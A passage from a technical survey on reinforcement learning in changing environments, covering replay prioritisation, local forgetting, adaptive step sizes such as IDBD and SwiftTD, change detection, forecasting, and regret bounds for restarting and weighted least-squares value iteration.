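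Experiments have used prediction errors both to down-weight transitions and to favour them. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that gave less weight to transitions the walker's model predicted badly. It performed nearly the same as the full history, with returns of 163 against 177 after the permanent weakening and 464 against 481 under alternation. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) instead favours transitions that the model predicts badly or has rarely trained on, and it reports much faster adaptation. The two results are compatible, because soon after a change the badly predicted transitions are mostly fresh. Curious Replay also favours new transitions with small prediction errors, because their training count starts at zero.

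In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trains the part of the agent that learns values on sequences with large TD errors, and the part that improves the policy on sequences with small ones. Balloch argues that a large TD error often means the value estimate is unreliable, and that a policy that follows an unreliable estimate can move in the wrong direction.

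A transition's priority can also combine its TD error with its age. Lee and Lee add to the TD-error priority a term that shrinks with age, so an old transition with a large TD error keeps a high priority however old it gets. Multiplying the two terms avoids this, because the shrinking age term eventually makes the priority low for any fixed TD error.

### Separating environment change from policy change

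*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* proposes a method called DEER, which tries to measure the effect of the environment directly. TD errors also change when the agent's policy improves. DEER therefore compares the value of an action before and after an environment change under the same policy:

D(s,a) = Q_new(s,a) − Q_old(s,a).

Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Both values use the same policy, so only the environment can make them differ. In practice, both are learned estimates, so errors in either one also affect D.

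Once DEER has detected a change, it gives each older transition the priority

2/(1 + e^|D|),

which is 1 if the value has not changed and approaches 0 as the difference grows. For newer transitions, the priority mixes |D| and the TD error. While recent rewards still differ clearly from earlier ones, |D| counts for more, which directs learning to the places where values have moved. Later the TD error takes over.

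However, a state's value can change even when a stored transition from it is still accurate. In the corridor, only the final step has a new reward, but every state has a new value. DEER would give the stale final step a priority of 0.54 and the accurate step before it 0.58. DEER can also give a stale transition too much priority. In the earlier two-regime example, state A was worth 0 in both regimes, so D is zero there and the stale transition from A to B gets the highest possible priority, even though it helped to produce a false value for A.

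The experiments used the soft actor-critic algorithm on four simulated bodies: an ant, a cheetah, a hopper and a double pendulum. Friction and joint damping changed halfway through training. Each result is an average over five runs. DEER improved performance by 11.54% over the best of four other replay methods. The cheetah experiments also varied the size of the change, and the table gives the average return over the 100,000 steps after each change.

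| Replay method | No change | 50% of the standard change | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | 11,895 | 11,790 | 9,856 |
| Best alternative | 11,975 | 11,024 | 8,044 |
| TD-error priorities | 11,835 | 10,267 | 5,204 |

At the largest change, DEER outperformed the best alternative by 22.53%. Prioritising by TD error alone gave the lowest return of the five methods, which fits the argument that it replays the wrong transitions after a change. But the comparison included neither uniform replay nor a simple window, so it is unclear how much of DEER's advantage comes from measuring D. Some of the advantage may come from favouring recent data, because newer transitions had higher priorities than older ones, especially soon after the change.

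### Deleting data only near new data

When only part of an environment changes, a window that drops stale data about that part also drops accurate data about the rest. A long memory keeps the accurate data but also the stale data. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposes deleting by age within each neighbourhood of states. When a new transition arrives, the learner finds all stored transitions that start from similar states and, if there are already enough, deletes the oldest. The learner therefore keeps its data about states it no longer visits.

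The method needs a measure of similarity. Early in training, the agent moves at random, and a neural network learns to place states close together if the agent can get from one to the other in a single step. The network then stays fixed.

The tests followed the design of van Seijen and colleagues' grid experiment, with retraining only near the exit whose reward had dropped. In a task where a weak car must climb a hill, only local forgetting led to nearly optimal behaviour from all starting points after the change. It stored about 30,000 transitions, while the best ordinary memory stored all 4.5 million. In a small grid world, two large ordinary memories also led to nearly optimal behaviour, but only for a time. Transitions from the retraining zone accumulated until too small a share of the training data covered the rest of the grid.

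Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues showed the errors more directly in a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, where they plotted the rewards that the agent's model predicted. The reward at one target had fallen from 4 to 1. With a large ordinary memory, the model predicted about 2.5, the average of equal numbers of old and new rewards. With a small memory, it predicted about 1 but no longer predicted the unchanged reward at the other target. With local forgetting, its predictions were accurate at the changed target and accurate enough elsewhere.

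These experiments changed only rewards, in tasks where exploration is easy. If transitions change, states that used to be close may no longer be close, so the agent would also have to update its measure of similarity. Local forgetting cannot remove stale data about places the agent has not revisited, and it deletes old data that would become accurate again if earlier conditions returned.

For a table of values, local forgetting amounts to keeping the last few visits to each state, so rare states no longer drop out as they do from an ordinary window. With linear features, however, spreading the memory fairly evenly over the states, rather than in proportion to how often the agent visits them, can move the fixed point. It also breaks up the long runs of consecutive transitions that keep linear TD stable, so the weights could in principle diverge.

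### Old data under a changing policy

A medium-sized memory is often best even in a fixed environment, because the agent's policy changes. In *Policy as Data*, Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026) store estimates of how much better each action was than the policy's average. These estimates go out of date as the policy improves. They tried memories of 300,000 to 1,000,000 entries across twelve Atari games. The best size varied by game but was often 500,000. In Seaquest, the average score was 5,484 with the smallest memory, 14,158 with 500,000 entries and 13,843 with the largest. In Breakout, the average fell steadily from 369 to 314 as the memory grew.

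In another experiment, with buffer sizes from 50,000 to 1,000,000 transitions, soft actor-critic performed best when its ordinary replay buffer held around 100,000. Every stored reward and next state was still accurate, so an improvement from discarding old transitions does not prove that the environment has changed.

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng et al., 2026) reports a similar effect in training language models, whose policies can change a lot in a few updates. Standard prioritised replay consistently made results worse, because old sequences with high priorities dominated the training. When each priority was multiplied by e^(−age/τ), where τ sets how quickly it fades, replay gave better results than training only on new data. Age is a good indicator of staleness here because a policy in training seldom returns to an earlier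 version of itself.

### From neural networks to linear TD

Most of these experiments measure return rather than value error. An agent can act well even if all its values are wrong by the same amount, and a small error can make it act badly if it reverses an important choice. Stale transitions also affect the value estimates less directly in DreamerV3 than in TD(0). They first distort the model of the environment, and the agent then learns its values from sequences that the model generates.

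Some causes of slow adaptation are specific to neural networks. An update for one state can change the predictions for many others, so a network that trains only on recent data may lose what it had learned about the rest of the environment. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it does not happen with a table of values. Linear features can also spread errors between states, but the features stay fixed. Balloch adds that the large TD errors after a sudden change can cause such large updates that a network overshoots and loses what it had learned.

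Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues cite a comparison that suggests these effects matter. In the same kind of test, with a local change in reward, an agent with a linear model adapted, but a neural-network version of the same method did not. A deep agent's failure to adapt is therefore weak evidence that linear TD would fail with the same data.

The direction of the walker results should carry over to linear TD more readily than their size, because the trade-off between bias and noise applies to any learner that averages its data. But the 40–50% threshold and the harm from a 10,000-transition window depend on how much data DreamerV3 needs, and linear TD with a few dozen features may need far less. To test this directly, an experimenter could run linear TD in a small environment with lasting and recurring changes, where the current fixed point can be calculated, and measure the tracking error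 for windows shorter and longer than each regime.

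## Setting the memory when the rate of change is unknown

A learner's best step size depends on the drift and noise, which are seldom known. The learner usually has to infer both from the same rewards and transitions that it uses to estimate the values.

### Why TD errors are ambiguous

In the one-state example with γ = 0.9 and a reward variance of 1, a single TD error of −1.5 could easily be noise. Averaging many TD errors removes most of the noise, but an average of −0.2 could still have several causes. The mean reward may have just dropped from 1 to 0.8 while the estimate is still 10. Or the mean reward may still be 1, and the estimate may have started at 12 and not yet come down.

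Poor features cause errors that never average out. In the earlier example where a fair coin picks between states with rewards 2 and 0, a learner with one constant feature settles on a value of 10 for both states. Its TD errors average +1 in one state and −1 in the other, even though the environment isn't changing and learning has finished.

The size of the TD errors is not much more informative. When the one-state value moves by 0.01 per update, lowering the step size from 0.16 to 0.05 raises the squared tracking error from 1.20 to 4.25 but the mean squared TD error only from 1.012 to 1.043. Slightly noisier rewards would cause the same 3% increase.

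With several states, the estimates with the smallest TD errors can be wrong. If the two coin states have separate table entries, the correct values of 11 and 9 give a mean squared TD error of 0.81, because the next state is random. The incorrect estimates 10.55 and 9.45 give 0.45, because the target varies less when the estimates are closer together. A learner that chose its step size purely to minimise squared TD errors could therefore favour bad estimates.

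### Combining trackers with different step sizes

Khodadadian avoids choosing a step size by running many copies of the learner at once. The copies, called trackers, use step sizes of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, down to 1/T or just below for a run of T rounds. A run of 10,000 rounds needs 15 trackers. The method's prediction is a weighted average of the trackers' estimates, and the weights start out equal.

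After each prediction, the method receives an extra observation Y of the current values. Y may be noisy, but its average must equal the correct values, given everything the learner has seen so far. The method then multiplies each tracker's weight by

exp(−‖estimate − Y‖²/(8B²))

and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. B is a known limit on the size of the values, and the method clips any estimates that lie outside the possible range. Trackers whose estimates are often far from Y lose weight exponentially fast.

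The expected squared distance from Y equals the squared tracking error plus the variance of Y, which is the same for every tracker. Differences in average score therefore reflect differences in tracking error, which is not true of differences in TD error when there are several states.

For J+1 trackers, the theorem guarantees that

summed squared error of the combination ≤ that of the best tracker + 8B² log(J+1),

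where both errors are expected values. The proof follows the total weight before rescaling. At the end of the run, this total is at least 1/(J+1) times the factor that the best tracker has kept. If the combination had done much worse than the best tracker, the total would have fallen below that level.

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, B is 10 and the penalty for 15 trackers is about 2,170, or 0.22 per round over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, it is 0.0024 per round. With γ = 0.99, B is 100 and the penalty over 10,000 rounds is about 22 per round.

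The gaps between the step sizes add little error in the running example, where the value moves by 0.01 per update. The available step size nearest to 0.16 is 1/8, which has a squared error of 1.27 instead of 1.20. In general, the theorem allows up to four times the earlier bound at the best constant step size between 1/T and 1, plus the penalty. The weights can settle slowly, however. The tracker with step size 1/16 has a squared error of 2.87, and with B = 10 its weight takes about 500 rounds to fall by a factor of e relative to the weight of the tracker with step size 1/8.

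The guarantee compares the combination to a single step size held constant for the whole run. If fast drift follows a long quiet period, the scores from the quiet period still count, so the weights may take a long time to shift towards larger steps.

### Random-length rollouts and direct smoothing

The extra observations are hard to obtain. Khodadadian gets them from a simulator that can start in any state. For each state, the method draws a random length L, which equals ℓ with probability (1−γ)γ^ℓ. It follows the current transition probabilities for L steps, observes the reward at that step and divides it by 1−γ. The reward ℓ steps ahead then contributes with weight γ^ℓ on average, as in the definition of the value.

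A rollout takes 1/(1−γ) simulator calls on average, or 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. An ordinary TD update takes one call per state, which all the trackers can share. The environment must not change during a rollout, so an agent learning from a single stream of experience cannot obtain these observations. Scoring the trackers also requires knowing how often the policy visits each state in the long run.

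A learner that has these observations may not need TD at all. It can smooth them directly with

u ← (1−a)u + aY,

where u is the estimate and a is a step size. In the one-state example, this is the same as TD with a = ηκ. For larger tables, Khodadadian compares the error bounds for the two methods at a = ηκ. The terms for the initial error and for movement are identical, but the noise term is proportional to B² for direct smoothing and to σ²/κ² for TD.

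For a table with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, B² is 100, while σ²/κ² can be as large as 16,400 under the general noise limit from earlier. At that limit, direct smoothing has the smaller bound for every discount factor above about 0.41. The actual noise in TD can be far below the limit, so the smaller bound does not prove that smoothing is more accurate. Smoothing also avoids the simulator calls needed for the TD updates, and Khodadadian does not claim any sampling advantage over smoothing.

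Direct smoothing still requires choosing a value for a. The same weighting method could combine several smoothers with different values of a, because each prediction is made before the observation used to score it. Khodadadian leaves open how to adapt the step size using only the samples that TD already receives.

### Learning a step size for each feature

Incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), which Richard Sutton introduced in 1992, needs no extra observations. It gives every feature its own step size and adjusts it as data arrive. Sutton designed it for supervised prediction, where the learner sees the target after each prediction. Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues (2018), in *TIDBD*, adapted it to TD learning. For linear TD(0), their rule is

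log ηᵢ ← log ηᵢ + ζδφᵢhᵢ

θᵢ ← θᵢ + ηᵢδφᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ[1 − ηᵢφᵢ²]⁺ + ηᵢδφᵢ.

Here δ is the TD error, [x]⁺ is the larger of x and zero, and ζ is the meta step size, which controls how fast the step sizes change. The middle line is ordinary linear TD with a separate step size for each feature. Updating the logarithm of each step size keeps the step size positive and changes it by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

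The rule uses the correlation between the current update and recent ones. The memory hᵢ is a fading sum of recent changes to weight i. If the new change has the same sign as hᵢ, the weight has been moving in one direction and larger steps would have got it there sooner, so the step size grows. If the signs differ, the earlier steps probably overshot, so the step size shrinks.

In the one-state example, lag caused by drift gives successive TD errors the same sign on average, which raises the step size. Noise lowers it, because a reward that is high by chance raises the estimate and makes the next TD errors slightly lower. With a very small ζ and the value moving by 0.01 per update, the two effects balance at a step size of about 0.13, where the squared error is 1.25, close to the minimum of 1.20. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Kearney,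 Veeriah and colleagues, 2019) also derives a version that allows for the weights' effect on the next state's estimate. With that version, the two effects balance at exactly the best step size for this example, about 0.16.

Both versions can fail when the noise is correlated. If the errors in successive rewards have a correlation of 0.9, the best step size falls to about 0.06. But high rewards then tend to follow high rewards, so the updates keep the same sign for a while, as they would under drift, and the rule raises the step size when it should lower it.

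### Results on drifting predictions

In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) tested IDBD on supervised problems with known patterns of drift. In one, the target was a weighted sum of 20 random inputs. Fifteen of the correct weights were always 0. The other five were 1 or −1, and every 20 samples one of those five changed sign. IDBD learned small step sizes for the constant weights and large ones for the changing weights. Its error was as low as that of a learner that was given the 15 constant weights and used the best constant step size for the other five.

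In the second problem, a single value took a random step each time, and the learner observed it with noise of variance 1. If the steps have variance s², the best step size is

(−s² + √(s⁴ + 4s²))/2,

which is about 0.10 for s = 0.1 and 0.91 for s = 3. The experimenters drew a new s between 0 and 3 every 50,000 steps, and IDBD followed the best step size closely. RMSProp, a popular method for training neural networks, moved its step size in the wrong direction. It divides each update by the typical size of recent ones, so when faster drift made the errors larger, it took smaller steps.

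IDBD still needs a suitable ζ. When Degris and colleagues increased the size of the five changing weights from 0.1 to 10, the best ζ shifted by five orders of magnitude. The step sizes can also become unstable, because a long run of updates in one direction makes hᵢ large and the step size then grows exponentially. Sutton originally dealt with this by capping both the step sizes and their changes.

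Evidence for the TD version under drift is less direct. In the 2018 experiments by Kearney and colleagues, TIDBD predicted the position of a robot's gripper while people controlled the robot. With one type of eligibility trace, it had a lower error than ordinary TD and two other adaptive methods at every value of λ tested. The people's behaviour may have changed during the task, but the experiments did not control or measure this. *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta* (Günther, Ady and colleagues, 2019) used 30 minutes of data from a prosthetic arm with 108 sensor readings. A version of TIDBD with a safeguard against overshooting did about as well as TD with a carefully hand-tuned step size, and its main advantage was that it did not need that tuning.

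A newer method, SwiftTD, addresses both the instability and a mismatch in TIDBD's objective. Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024), in *SwiftTD*, point out that TIDBD adjusts its step sizes to reduce the one-step TD error even when the weights are learning from multi-step targets. It can then fail to increase the step sizes of useful features. SwiftTD instead uses

log ηᵢ ← log ηᵢ + (ζ/ηᵢ)δpᵢ,

where pᵢ is a trace that fades by γλ at each step and accumulates the products φᵢhᵢ. A TD error can therefore also affect the step sizes of features that were active earlier.

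SwiftTD also limits the rate of learning, Σηᵢφᵢ², the fraction of a prediction error that one update removes. If this fraction exceeds the limit, 0.5 by default, the method scales down the update and shrinks the step sizes of the active features. *Swift-Sarsa* (2025) applies the same ideas to learning which actions to take. In its experiments, shrinking the step sizes helped when they started too large.

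Javed and colleagues tested SwiftTD on predicting rewards in Atari games, using a linear learner with 112,916 features. After 216,000 steps, it had a lower error than a standard TD(λ) method in every game, in some cases by a factor of ten. But the policies came from fully trained agents, and the rules of the games did not change. The results therefore show that SwiftTD learns quickly from a long stream of experience, but they do not measure how well it tracks a changing value function.

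### Detecting a change and restarting

Adaptive step sizes adjust the memory gradually. A change detector instead keeps the memory long until there is enough evidence of a change, and then restarts the estimate. Requiring stronger evidence delays the restart.

Suppose a long history shows that rewards have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The learner averages new rewards in blocks of 225 and raises an alarm if a block's average is more than z standard errors from 1. One standard error is 1/15, so a drop in the mean to 0.8 moves the expected average by three standard errors. If the change comes at the start of a block, the test has the following properties.

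| Threshold z | Average steps between false alarms | Average delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,900 | 267 |
| 3 | 83,000 | 450 |
| 4 | 3.6 million | 1,418 |

To compare the error from false alarms with the error from delay, suppose the learner estimates the value by dividing the average reward by κ, with γ = 0.9. After the change, its estimate is off by about 2, so each step of delay adds about 4 to the summed squared error. A false alarm that deletes 10,000 accurate rewards adds about 900 over the next 10,000 steps, because the learner must average out the noise again. If real changes come once every 100,000 steps, false alarms and delay together add roughly 19,000 per change at z = 2, 3,000 at z = 3 and 6,000 at z = 4.

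After an alarm, the learner could keep the latest block to avoid starting from nothing. But after a false alarm at z = 3, that block's average is off by at least 0.2, so the restarted estimate is off by at least 2.

If a detector uses TD errors, the learner's own updates also shrink the errors it relies on. With η = 0.1, the TD errors average −0.2 just after the drop but only about −0.08 over the first 225 updates. Testing the rewards, or TD errors from a frozen copy of the estimate, avoids this. A learner that tests 100 states separately at the same threshold also raises 100 times as many false alarms per round of tests as one that tests a single state.

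The earlier comparison of windows with the full history showed that deleting data can help before a test is likely to detect the change. Yang and colleagues used data from their simulated walker to show that deleting data can also be the wrong choice after a clear detection. For each episode, they estimated how strongly the joints responded to the motors and looked for shifts in that response. They labelled an earlier period stale if its response differed from that of the latest period by more than three standard errors. From these labels, they estimated the size of the change and the age–staleness score. Their rule was to use a window of recent data only if the estimated loss of strength was at least 40% and the score was at least 0.87.

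The method detected the permanent loss of half the motors' strength in all five runs, each time one episode late, but it chose the better option, the window, in only three. In one of the other two runs, it estimated the loss at 36% and the score at 0.72, both too low. In the other, it estimated the loss at 43%, but the score at 0.47 instead of the true value of 1.

Across 24 recorded histories with permanent or recurring changes, the rule made 19 correct choices. Some of these were correct by accident, because the method missed later switches but kept the old data after underestimating the size of the change. The estimated response could also drift when the robot had not changed. These results may be optimistic, since the method used complete recordings and its thresholds came from experiments on the same walker.

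A detector that works during learning is also limited to past data. The first time conditions change, that data cannot show whether the old conditions will return, but the value of keeping old transitions depends on whether they do.

### Forecasting instead of forgetting

Forgetting brings an estimate closer to present conditions, whereas forecasting predicts how conditions will continue to change. The difference matters for values because they depend on future rewards. The current fixed point is the correct value only if today's rewards and probabilities last. If the mean reward instead keeps falling by 0.001 per step, the expected discounted return is lower than the current fixed point by 0.09 for γ = 0.9 and by 9.9 for γ = 0.99, so even an estimate that matched the fixed point exactly would be too high.

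Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, study forecasting for systems such as video recommendation, in which each decision gives one reward and does not affect the next situation. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would perform using data from a different policy. They describe an earlier method, Prognosticator, that divides the data into K periods and estimates the policy's value in each. It then fits a trend to these estimates and extends it:

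V̂(K+d) = ψ(K+d)ᵀ(ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ΨᵀY.

Here Y lists the K past estimates, d is the number of periods ahead, and ψ(k) is a vector describing period k, such as (1, k) for a straight line. The rows of Ψ are the vectors ψ(k) for the past periods.

A straight line removes the lag of an average under steady drift, but it has more noise. Suppose the value changes by g per period and each past estimate has independent noise of variance s². For the next period, the expected squared errors are

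- average of all K periods: g²(K+1)²/4 + s²/K
- straight line: s²(4K+2)/(K(K−1)).

A fitted line forecasts better than an average of all the periods exactly when the true slope g is larger than the standard error of the fitted slope. With ten periods, that standard error is 0.11s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each period. But a learner could also average only the most recent periods, and with the best choice of window, this average forecasts better than the line unless the slope is above about 0.19s.

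The line's forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. With ten periods of data, the forecast variance rises from 0.47s² for the next period to 2.65s² for ten periods ahead. The trend may also stop. If a value falls steadily from 10 to 8 over ten periods and then stays at 8, the line forecasts 6 after another ten periods. Even the average of the first ten periods, 9, is closer to the true value.

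Shimizu and colleagues raise two related objections to Prognosticator. Frequent changes leave little data per period, so the past estimates are noisy. A simple curve in time may also not resemble the real pattern, which biases the forecast. Their own method uses past records from comparable times. To forecast a Monday, for instance, it gives extra weight to past Mondays and none to other days, and it uses a fitted model of rewards to adjust for remaining differences. Finer categories of time reduce bias but leave fewer matching records, which increases the variance.

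In a simulation with eight seasons, researchers used 1,000 records from one year to forecast values in the next. Their method followed the seasonal changes, while Prognosticator's forecasts were sometimes far off. When the seasons had little influence on rewards, all the methods performed similarly. For recurring changes, a window of recent data would discard last year's matching season, and a straight-line fit would treat part of the cycle as a lasting trend.

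They also trained recommendation policies on a month of data from a video-sharing app and evaluated them on the following month. Their method had an average value of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator and 1.48 for the best method that ignored time. The standard deviations across ten runs ranged from 0.31 to 0.70, so this is weaker evidence than the simulation. Applying the same approach to TD learning would also require forecasting the transition probabilities, because future values depend on which states the agent will reach.

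## What outdated values do to decisions

Agents estimate values mainly to choose actions. An outdated estimate reduces an agent's reward only if it changes the agent's choices, but the loss can then be many times the error in the estimate.

### From value error to lost reward

Let V*(s) be the optimal value of state s. Suppose an agent's estimates V̂ are within e of V* in every state. The agent knows the current rewards and transition probabilities, and it takes the greedy action, the one with the highest score

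r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V̂(s′).

Replacing V̂ with V* would change each score by at most γe. The best action's score can therefore be γe too low while another action's is γe too high, so the action that the agent chooses is worse than the best by at most 2γe. The agent can make a similar mistake at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses gives a total of at most

2γe/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.9, this limit is 18 times the value error. A small example reaches it. State B is a dead end without rewards. In state A, the agent can move to B for a reward of 0 or stay for a reward of −1.8. It should move at once, and both optimal values are 0. If old estimates put A at 1 and B at −1, each is off by 1 and both actions score −0.9. An agent that breaks the tie by staying will stay forever and lose 1.8/0.1 = 18.

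TD learning usually evaluates the agent's current policy rather than the best one. In that case, the same argument bounds how much worse the new greedy policy can be than the current one.

Errors don't reduce the agent's return if the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than 2γe, because the agent still chooses the best action. Errors shared by all states, which TD is slowest to correct, also don't reduce the return unless some actions end the episode. For example, if every value falls by 2 and γ is 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 36, but the old estimates still rank the actions correctly.

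The exact loss depends only on the actions the agent chooses. Musavi and Ornik (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, write it as a sum over the states the agent visits. Each visit adds the difference in optimal value between the best action and the one the agent took.

### Improvements in actions the agent has stopped taking

When an agent chooses its own actions, its value estimates also determine which data it collects. It soon learns from the rewards if an action it uses gets worse, but it gets no new data if an action it has abandoned gets better.

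Suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.5 and option B gives 0.3. After 8,000 steps, B's average rises to 0.9. An agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate keeps choosing A, so it never updates its estimate for B. Its estimate for A is correct and its TD errors average zero, but after the change it receives 0.4 less reward per step than it would by choosing B.

Occasional random exploration helps the agent discover that B has improved, but old data delay the discovery. If the agent tries B once every 40 steps, it has 200 observations of B when the change happens. Leaving noise aside, it needs more than 100 new observations to lift B's average above 0.5, which takes about 4,000 steps. If the average covers only the last 1,000 steps, it includes just 25 observations of B, and nine new ones are enough. Collecting them takes about 360 steps.

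Many algorithms with proven guarantees explore through optimism. They add a bonus to each action's estimated value and take the action with the highest total, called its upper confidence bound (UCB). An action's bonus shrinks as data on it accumulate. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that such an agent, once it has enough samples, may keep taking the formerly best action forever. Deleting old data removes stale information and also raises the bonuses, so the agent explores again.

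The drawback is that the agent retries bad actions even when nothing has changed. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that the worst-case loss of the standard sliding-window UCB method exceeds the best achievable rate, even if the environment changes at most once.

### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret compares an agent with one that always uses the best policy for the current environment. For K episodes of H steps each, without discounting, it is

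Σₖ [V*ₖ(sₖ) − Vₖ^(πₖ)(sₖ)],

where sₖ is the starting state of episode k and πₖ is the policy that the agent uses. Both values refer to the environment in force during that episode. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T = KH, the average loss per step goes to zero.

Zhou and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order B^(1/3)T^(2/3), where B is the variation budget, ignoring factors that depend on the number of features and the episode length. In their hard case, the first action of an episode leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step or to one that gives no reward. The chance of reaching the rewarding state depends slightly on how well the action matches a hidden pattern, which changes at regular intervals, too soon for the agent to learn it reliably.

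The average loss per step in this bound is (B/T)^(1/3), so it does not go to zero if B grows in proportion to T. The typical tracking error of TD at its best constant step size also grows with the cube root of the movement per step.

### Least-squares value iteration with restarts

Zhou and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features φ(s,a) of the state and action. The action values of every policy are then linear in the same features, so there is no approximation error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the agent recomputes its values as follows:

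1. It starts with the last step of the episode, after which no reward remains.
2. For each stored transition from that step, it forms a target: the reward plus the highest estimated action value in the next state.
3. It fits weights to these targets by regularised least squares, w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢ × targetᵢ, with Λ = I + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ.
4. It sets the action value to φᵀw + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), but never above H. The second term is the exploration bonus, and β sets its size.
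5. It moves back one step and repeats the calculation, until it reaches the first step.

The agent then plays the episode, always taking the action with the highest value. After every W steps, it deletes all its data and restarts. When the values are stored in a table, the bonus is β/√(n+1), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, at that step of the episode, since the last restart. Each restart resets n to zero, which raises the bonus for actions the agent had already tried and makes them worth trying again.

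As with least-squares TD, new information spreads at once, but data from different environments produce the values of a mixture. Suppose the reward weights have changed by b since the restart and the transition weights by c. After n episodes with d features, the estimate at the start of an episode can then fall below the optimal value by up to

H(b + Hc)√(dn).

Changes in transitions carry an extra factor of H, just as they carried an extra factor of 1/(1−γ) in the discounted case.

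Leaving out d and H, the regret bound is of order T/√W + BW^(3/2), the same form as Iten and colleagues' bound for resets and windows. The best W is again proportional to √(T/B), which gives a regret of order B^(1/4)T^(3/4). For a million steps and a budget of 1, ignoring all constants, the agent would restart every 1,000 steps and lose about 0.03 per step, compared with a lower bound of 0.01 per step.

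Few agents would know how much the environment changes between restarts, but one that did could enlarge its bonuses to cover the bias. This would shrink the second term to BW and the regret to B^(1/3)T^(2/3).

In a simulation with 15 states and seven actions, Zhou and colleagues cycled through five environments, changing to the next every 100 episodes. Each environment had a large reward at the end of one correct sequence of actions and small rewards for leaving it. The agent with restarts earned far more than the same method without them, whether the changes were sudden or gradual. Zhou and colleagues divided the theoretical bonus by 1,000, so the experiment supports restarting in general more than the exact method in the theorem.

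### Least-squares value iteration with exponential weights

In *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Touati and Vincent use the same backward calculation but multiply the weight of old data by a forgetting factor μ after every episode instead of deleting the data.

The bonus needs a second matrix, because the noise in a weighted average depends on the squares of the weights. For a table, with ωᵢ as the weight of observation i, the bonus is

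β√(1 + Σωᵢ²)/(1 + Σωᵢ).

After 100 very recent tries, this is about 0.1β. With μ = 0.99 and no further tries, it rises to 0.13β after 229 episodes and 0.5β after 458, so the agent's incentive to try a neglected action returns gradually.

Touati and Vincent show that the estimates follow the values of a weighted average of past environments. They split the error at each step into bias and noise in the rewards, bias and noise in the transitions, and the error in the next step's estimated value. This last part carries bias from later steps back to the start of the episode.

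To bound the bias, they treat recent and older transitions separately. Recent ones can mislead only as much as the environment has changed since the agent recorded them. Older ones could be arbitrarily wrong, but their total weight is small. Balancing bias against noise gives

log(1/μ) = √(B/(dK)).

With 100,000 episodes, ten features and a budget of 1, the memory covers about 1,000 episodes. The regret again grows as B^(1/4)K^(3/4). Touati and Vincent expect weights to suit gradual change and restarts to suit sudden change.

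### A correction to the published rates

Several earlier papers had claimed the better rate, T^(2/3), for windows, weights and restarts in linear bandits, where an action's reward is linear in its features. Their proofs assumed that a drift in the true parameters could shift the least-squares estimate by no more than the size of the drift.

Fitting one set of weights to observations from before and after a change can produce an error much larger than the change itself. In an example with two features, the true weights are initially (1, 0), and an action with features (1, 0) gives a reward of 1. The true weights then become (0, 0), and an action with features (1, 0.1) gives a reward of 0. Without regularisation, the only weights that fit both observations are (1, −10). The true first weight changed by 1, but the estimate of the second is now wrong by 10, even though its true value stayed at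 0.

Touati and Vincent corrected the analysis, and so did Zhao, Zhang and colleagues in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021). With the correction, the bias bound grows by a factor of √(dW), and the rate for all three kinds of forgetting worsens to T^(3/4). Wang Chi Cheung, David Simchi-Levi and Ruihao Zhu, who had published the first of the flawed proofs, kept the better rate by assuming that the actions' feature vectors are orthogonal, which rules out cases like the one above.

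The correction also undermines a comparison by Zhou and colleagues. Without restarts, their regret bound becomes vacuous once the total change exceeds about 1/√T, while the bandit bounds of the time remained informative under much larger changes. They concluded that planning over many steps makes a learner more sensitive to drift. The corrected bandit bound also becomes vacuous at about 1/√T, so the dependence on T no longer supports that conclusion.

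Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, reached the better rate with a different method, MASTER. It starts copies of an ordinary learning algorithm at random times and schedules them to run for different lengths of time. The agent always follows the active copy with the shortest schedule. Short runs reveal large changes quickly, and longer ones reveal smaller changes. MASTER restarts everything when the results no longer fit a nearly constant environment.

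For environments with linear rewards and transitions, the rates are now as follows.

| Method | Regret | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic restarts | B^(1/4)T^(3/4) | Total variation budget |
| Restarts with larger bonuses | B^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Change between restarts |
| Exponential weights | B^(1/4)T^(3/4) | Total variation budget |
| MASTER | B^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Neither |
| Lower bound for any method | B^(1/3)T^(2/3) | – |

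A better rate does not guarantee better results over a realistic number of steps. In bandit simulations from *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024), MASTER mostly did worse than methods with an explicit change detector.

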